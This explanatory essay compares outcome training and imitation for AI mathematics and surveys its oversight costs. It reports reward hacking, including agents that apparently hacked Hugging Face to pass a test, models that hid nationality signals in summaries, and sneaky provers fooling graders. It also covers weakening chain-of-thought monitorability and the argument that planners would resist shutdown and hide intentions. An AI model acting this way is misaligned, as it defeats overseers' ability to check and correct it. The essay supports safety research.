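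This comparison treats all information as equally useful. Many of the 20,000 bits concern choices that don't matter, such as whether the author wrote "so" or "therefore", while the verdict is about whether the answer is right. A verifier can also return more than a verdict. A score that is equally likely to fall in any of 1,024 ranges carries 10 bits, and Lean's error messages show which step failed. Above all, human text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has written, however efficiently a model learns from the text.

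Ord's argument is stronger as a reason to begin with imitation. Copying human work can raise a model's chance of success from almost zero to a level where it can learn from verdicts. Ineffable plans to skip this stage, so it will need tasks that an untrained model can sometimes complete, which are harder to find outside games like Go.

### Pressure for results, pressure for a method

A company that wants a faster algorithm has no particular reason to care how a model learned to find it. AlphaEvolve's customers get search with models whose weights stay fixed, and nothing in Google's published figures suggests that they would pay more for retraining. Outcome training is worth adding only if it makes results cheaper or reaches results that search can't.

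If outcome training costs $10 million and cuts the average cost of solving a problem from $1,000 to $100, it pays for itself after about 11,000 problems. A mathematician with ten problems should therefore pay for the longer search, while a company that serves millions of users should train the model. If the untrained model would need a trillion attempts to solve a problem, no realistic search budget is enough, and training may be worthwhile even for that one problem.

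Large laboratories rarely make this choice separately for each problem. They already use rewards to train their general models for jobs such as programming, and can then use the same models to look for theorems or flaws in encryption at little extra training cost. Much of the pressure to use outcome training therefore comes from ordinary commercial work and would remain even if nobody paid for superhuman mathematics.

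## What does training on outcomes cost in human oversight?

Outcome training rewards any method that passes the check, so it can lead to results that no person has found. This freedom also worries many safety researchers. Imitation training makes a model easier to supervise as a side effect, because a model that learned from human text tends to write its reasoning in ordinary language and act in ways that people recognize.

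The second effect comes from next-word prediction. If people in the training text usually thank a shopkeeper, training makes the model more likely to write "thank you" in the same situation, whether or not politeness gets it anything. A system that learns only from rewards has no such tendency. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of watching someone queue for ice cream. A pure reward-learner finds out that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue if it can get ice cream some other way.

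A model that copies familiar human behavior can also copy lying and cheating, but supervisors have a lifetime of practice at spotting human kinds of dishonesty.

### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Steven Byrnes works on how to give reinforcement learning systems safe goals. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will eventually learn mostly from experience, but thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. Silver and Sutton suggest calculating rewards from measurements of the world and adjusting the formula when users are unhappy. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

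Byrnes first objects that the system could hack this reward. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also depends on the user's feedback, the system has an incentive to pressure the user into praising it. Reweighting the measurements, even a hundred of them, doesn't help if every possible formula has flaws like these. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that such failures will be a serious problem for future systems because developers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language.

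His second objection is that a system may not end up pursuing its reward at all. A system that plans ahead chooses between plans using a learned estimate of their value, like the value output of AlphaGo Zero's network, and this estimate can be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because they judge in advance that taking it is a bad idea, even though it would feel rewarding. The person may even take a medicine that blocks the drug's effects. This is wise for the person, but a designer would be alarmed if an AI system edited its own rewards in the same way.

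Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the system off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and then fail badly, because a good enough planner would try to avoid being switched off and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

Much of Byrnes's argument depends on this last step, which nobody can test yet because the systems he has in mind don't exist. The argument applies most directly to systems that would learn without human text, like the one Silver's company wants to build. He thinks today's language models still get most of their behavior from people, although he sees small but increasing amounts of callous behavior as developers train them more on outcomes. His examples also involve systems that make long-term plans and can affect people, and a theorem prover doesn't need to do either.

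### A prover that nobody has to trust

One answer to Byrnes is that in formal mathematics the prover's goals don't matter. AlphaProof can only write tactics, and a proof that the kernel accepts is just as good even if AlphaProof meant to deceive everyone.

A malicious prover could still waste computing time or exploit a bug in the kernel, as the false Collatz disproof did. People can guard against this by limiting the prover's computing time and checking its proofs with several independent kernels, without knowing anything about its internals.

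Byrnes argues against relying on people to block an AI system's bad actions, because the system would be an increasingly capable and inventive opponent. This objection is weaker for a prover, because a sound kernel accepts only valid steps, however inventive the prover becomes.

However, this defense covers only what the kernel checks. Suppose a developer gives a general agent the same reward, a pass from Lean, along with a command line and internet access. The agent could write a proof, but it could also tamper with the checking program or steal a password to get more computing power for its search. If it steals the password and then finds a valid proof, Lean still accepts the proof, because Lean checks only the finished file, not how the agent produced it.

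A real example of this risk occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, apparently to get a passing score. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that the agents had spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

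General models have already replaced specialized provers for many open problems, even though specialized provers are the safest design. A developer can recover much of that safety by allowing a general model only to edit one Lean file. But the same model may also answer email and manage servers elsewhere. AlphaProof's network can't carry bad habits into those jobs because it can only write Lean, but a general model might.

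### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether habits spread in this way. They used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that correct programs would fail. For example, if a test wrongly expects a doubling program to turn 3 into 7, the program can pass by returning 7 whenever the input is 3. Another trick is to end the program before any test runs. The instructions included hints about such tricks.

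They then tested the model outside programming. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect AI misbehavior. In another, it worked for a trading firm and could gain a bigger role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also held long conversations with the model to look for other kinds of misbehavior.

The models' misbehavior scores rose as they learned to cheat on the programming tests. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

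Two remedies worked. One was fixing the flaws in the tests. The other, called inoculation prompting, was telling the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to be dishonest in general.

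Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 machine-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers then favored reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A model's answers about cheating can therefore be a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

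The experiment is limited because its scenarios were artificial and another language model did the scoring. Jose and Stastny also cite a separate replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

A remedy can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile.

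Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Prompts that resembled the one used in training brought the bad behavior back, even when they meant the opposite. These models learned by copying examples rather than by earning rewards, and the effect was smaller when they trained on their own answers, as they would in outcome training. Dubiński and colleagues consider the question important partly because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models.

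In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the wider misbehavior came with the cheating, and outcome training on sound tests didn't cause it. This is encouraging for mathematics, because Lean proofs are very hard to fake. But developers also train general models on programming and office work, where it is much easier to pass the checks by cheating.

### Why a model's reasoning is readable

Most leading language models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. A person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, gives two reasons why this can work.

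The first reason is that models need to write down intermediate results to solve hard problems. A transformer produces each word by passing information through a fixed series of layers, and it can only send a result from a late layer back to an early one by writing it as text and reading it again. The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

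People can follow a model's written reasoning because imitation training taught the model to use words much as people do. Outcome training rewards only the final result, so a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, and models have written "Let's hack" before cheating. Training a model to write reasoning that looks better could teach it to leave such remarks out. But outcome training doesn't reward clarity either, so a model could drift towards a shorthand that people can't follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of mixing languages was a mild example.

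Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that reasoning can stay perfectly readable and still reveal very little. They trained three models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

| Instructions | What earned the reward | How often the trained models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Going over the limit | 100% |
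| Score two answers that people had liked equally | Favoring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% |

Models trained with the correct rewards never did this on the first two tasks, and did so 11 to 15 per cent of the time on the third. Another language model read the reasoning to judge whether each model was trying to follow its instructions, and caught only 18 per cent of the reward hacking on average. Some models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers up to three times too long, although nobody had trained them to hide anything.

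These were mostly easy ways to cheat. Writing too much takes no planning, so a model can do it without mentioning it in its reasoning. A complicated fraud might be harder to carry out without writing down the steps. Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favor, and added this description to the instructions during training. The models then mentioned the real reward much more often.

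### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this. In one type, the testers add a hint to a question, and a second model tries to judge whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The second model is given Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. It did worse with Astra than with Sol when it had only the reasoning, and generally also when it had both, but it did better with Astra when it had only the actions.

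Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter, less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in two of the tests because Astra gave independent-sounding reasons for answers that the testers' changes had influenced.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' reasons, because a model that can solve a problem internally doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

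It isn't clear how far outcome training is responsible. OpenAI found that Astra had become much better at controlling its reasoning on request, for example by writing it in an unusual style, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and that changes to Astra's design didn't cause the improvement.

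Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before producing a word. In principle, this lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Astra seems to behave better than Sol even though it is harder to monitor. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks from its own employees' programming work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, but excluding tasks where either model mentioned this gave a similar result. The monitor could still have missed more of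 Astra's misbehavior, since Astra's reasoning gives it less information.

### Can people learn what AlphaZero knows?

Supervisors also need to understand why a superhuman system makes its choices, and research on chess gives some reason for optimism. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned without human games, so its knowledge was not necessarily organized the way people's is.

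AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI program could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each pattern.

In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

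The grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's moves, then studied its analysis of the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four found a larger share of the moves after studying the analysis, though one rose from 0 to 42 per cent and another only from 38 to 44 per cent. Together they found about 13 of 52 moves before and 24 of 52 afterwards.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier positions or from practice. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, not whether they became better players. The conditions for learning from a machine were also very good, since the researchers could examine AlphaZero's network directly and the grandmasters were among the best chess players in the world. Even after studying AlphaZero's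 analysis, they missed its move more than half the time.

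## Can the same results be reached while staying close to imitation?

A model that learns by copying people tends to reason in ordinary language and act in ways its supervisors recognize. A developer who wants to keep those advantages could skip outcome training, change what it rewards, or confine it to one small part of a system.

### Paying for more attempts

The simplest alternative is to leave a base model as it is and let it try a problem until a verifier accepts an answer. How long this takes depends on *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds. The model always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and is back where it started, with the same average number of attempts ahead of it. The average *N* therefore satisfies

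*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*

which gives *N* = 1/*p*. A model that succeeds one time in ten thousand needs ten thousand attempts on average.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, including the check, and $1 million of outcome training would raise the success rate to one in ten. The trained model then solves problems for an average of $1 each. Solving one problem costs about $1 million, nearly all of it for training, and solving a million costs $2 million. Searching with the base model would cost this much instead:

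| Base model's success rate | Search cost for one problem | Search cost for a million problems | Training becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 | $10 million | About 111,000 problems |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1 billion | About 1,000 problems |
| 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | $100 billion | About 10 problems |
| 1 in 1 billion | $100 million | $100 trillion | The first problem |

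If training uses *T* units of compute, each attempt uses *c*, and training raises the success rate from *p* to *q*, then training has saved as much compute as it used after *T* / (*c*/*p* − *c*/*q*) problems.

The "one problem" column applies to a single open theorem, but for a company with a million different problems, training is the better option in every row.

The bottom rows of the table are too favorable to training, because they assume that the same $1 million works at every level of difficulty. A model that almost never succeeds would first need easier problems to practice on. The drawback of search is that nobody knows *p* in advance. After a million failures in a row, a researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about three in a million, but it could still be one in a million or zero.

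Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help a language model on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. The model solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250, when the best single-attempt result from any system was 43 per cent. If every problem had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of being solved, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so the success rates must have varied widely between problems. Many of the unsolved problems probably belong in the lower rows of the table. The model's developer had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model.

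Search also loses some of the benefit of imitation. Each attempt may resemble human work, but search keeps only the one in thousands that passes the verifier. If half the passing answers exploit a flaw in the verifier, half of the search's results will be cheats. The idealized trained model from the reweighting formula would cheat just as often, but search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't learn to cheat on other tasks.

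### Rewarding answers that people can check

A developer can also keep outcome training but add a reward for answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

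In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

The remedy was a game between a large model, called the prover, and a learned grader whose pretraining used about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover earns rewards for convincing the grader, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The grader then trains on these solutions and learns to reject the wrong ones, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it in the next round.

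In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly found that Shawna is 9, then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 15 and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic was correct, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake.

By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, but the prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The grader also had to be the right size. Training became unstable with a grader ten times smaller, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

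In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided nearly all of the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a small grader can check, and earns rewards only if it keeps the solver's answer.

| Model | Accuracy on school word problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
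| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

A translation lets people check an answer, but it doesn't show them how the solver found it, so even a clear translation won't reveal bad habits the solver has learned. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a separate translator partly because training a model's own reasoning to look clear might teach the model to hide its intentions.

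Researchers can measure legibility without human readers by cutting a solution short and asking another model to finish it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of test. For example, if the problem is to find how many muffins a baker makes in a day, with 36 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, the second model should be able to predict the total of 54 from the start of a clear solution. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer openings from 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 models. The leading open models scored relatively poorly on legibility, so a model's reasoning doesn't automatically become easier to follow as its answers improve.

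Both prover games used school problems with known answers. For an open theorem, Lean could check correctness instead, and a translator could train on proofs that machines had found. But explaining a proof that no person understands is much harder than explaining the solution to a school problem.

### Copying a person with many helpers

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy a search that played better than the network alone. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar method, called iterated amplification, in which a person who can consult many copies of the model takes the place of the search. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the loop:

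1. A person splits a question into smaller ones, puts them to copies of the model, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies.
3. The second model, with help from copies of the first, answers a large number of new questions.
4. The first model learns to copy these answers, which makes it a better helper in the next round.

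The copies are useless at first, so the person begins with questions that are easy enough to answer alone.

In one experiment, a model had to work out where one of 64 items, like a card in a numbered deck, would end up after the same shuffle was repeated many times. To find a card's position after ten shuffles, one copy of the model works out its position after five, and another copy starts from there and works out the next five. Once the model can answer questions about five shuffles, it can learn to answer questions about ten.

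Christiano and colleagues tried five puzzles of this sort, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

Errors can build up from one level to the next. Suppose the model is right 99 per cent of the time about one shuffle, and each doubling needs two correct answers from the level below. Its accuracy will fall to about 53 per cent for 64 shuffles and 0.003 per cent for 1,024. The loss at each level was slight in the experiments, but the shuffling puzzle has only about six levels. A person could also catch some errors by noticing that two replies conflict.

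Go limits this problem because every game ends with a winner, even if both players make bad moves. In the discussion below his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense. A mathematician could get the same protection by keeping only the answers that Lean accepts, but that would turn the method back into expert iteration.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles don't answer the harder question of whether people can divide up the problems that matter. They argue that many copies don't have to work together efficiently, as long as they do somewhat better than one, and that organizations of people often outperform individuals. This is plausible for comparing two designs for a bus network, where different copies can examine the costs, the routes and the risks. It is less plausible for a theorem that depends on a new definition, because someone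 has to think of the definition before they can ask a copy to work with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, objected that the whole system might be unsafe even if every part of it is well-meaning. A copy that does one small step of a long calculation may have no information about what the calculation is for. Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished model generally won't solve problems by the steps the person used in training, so it may also be hard to follow. The method lets people control what the model learns to copy, but doesn't guarantee that they will understand how the model works.

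### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes when a system receives its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for what happens later. If a chess program sacrifices a rook on move 20 and wins on move 60, training makes the sacrifice more likely. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, does not use those later results. Instead, an overseer rates each action when the system takes it, based on how useful it looks for the rest of the task.

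In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Suppose varied and trivial tests both earn 0.1. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are varied and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training bases the reward for writing tests on the total, which is 0.7 for varied tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it encourages trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 that the tests themselves earn, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial ones.

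With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. Its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, better set. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower on its own tests but higher on the better set.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using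 nationality.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the loan task and scoring its decision, the hidden signals came back. This requirement is awkward for verifiable domains, whose main advantage is that a program can score the result.

Training with MONA also limits what a system can discover. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that top players thought was a blunder but that later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, for a program trained with MONA to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

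MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose an expert rates every possible move by the result she would expect if she took over afterwards, and her estimates are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a program that always picks the highest-rated move will do at least as well as she would. The program can pick any move she would have chosen, and it can do better when she would have overlooked the best one. If she could accurately judge each move by the result of perfect play afterwards, the program would play perfectly, but no human can judge moves that well in Go.

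How much MONA changes depends on what counts as a step. If a model writes a whole Lean proof in one step, the kernel's result is an immediate reward, so MONA allows training on it. The restriction matters for agents that take many actions, such as one that could tamper with a checker in one step to pass more easily in a later one. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

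### Keeping outcome training inside a tool

A developer can also train a narrow prover on outcomes and let a general model call it as a tool. The general model reads the problem, plans an argument in ordinary language and sends individual claims to the prover. People can read the plan, and the kernel checks the parts they can't follow.

The connection between the prover and the general model should be as narrow as possible. A prover that can return only Lean code has little opportunity to influence the general model. If it could also send advice in ordinary language, supervisors would have to worry about that advice. The developer must also avoid rewarding the general model when the combined system finds a proof, because that would train the general model on outcomes, which this design is meant to avoid.

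DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has this structure, but its general model had already learned from rewards and could solve the same nine Erdős problems without the prover. This suggests that the general model did most of the difficult reasoning. That is a problem for this proposal, because a narrow prover can't supply a plan that the general model can't think of.

The arrangement should work best when a problem splits into many claims that are easy to state but tedious to prove. A general model trained only by imitation might then plan well enough, much as a person with a calculator can do accounts that would take weeks by hand. The tests of AlphaProof Nexus didn't include such a model.

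### How the five compare

| Approach | What it keeps from imitation | What it gives up | Tried beyond the human best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with heavy search | Weights that outcome training hasn't changed | Affordable answers to the hardest problems | Nearly, by FunSearch, whose models had trained only on code |
| Training for legible answers | Solutions that people can check | Half the gain in accuracy, or very little with a separate translator | No, only school mathematics |
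| Iterated amplification | Answers that a person helped to produce | Ideas that don't divide into parts | No, only small puzzles |
| MONA | Plans that an overseer can foresee | Moves that look wrong until later | No, only small artificial tasks |
| Narrow prover as a tool | A readable plan from the general model | Problems whose plan the general model can't find | Yes, but with a general model that had learned from rewards |

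A developer could combine several of these methods. For example, a base model taught by a few examples to use a prover could try thousands of plans, and a translator could explain the one that worked. This would confine outcome training to the prover and the translator, but the search would still work only if the base model sometimes wrote a good plan.
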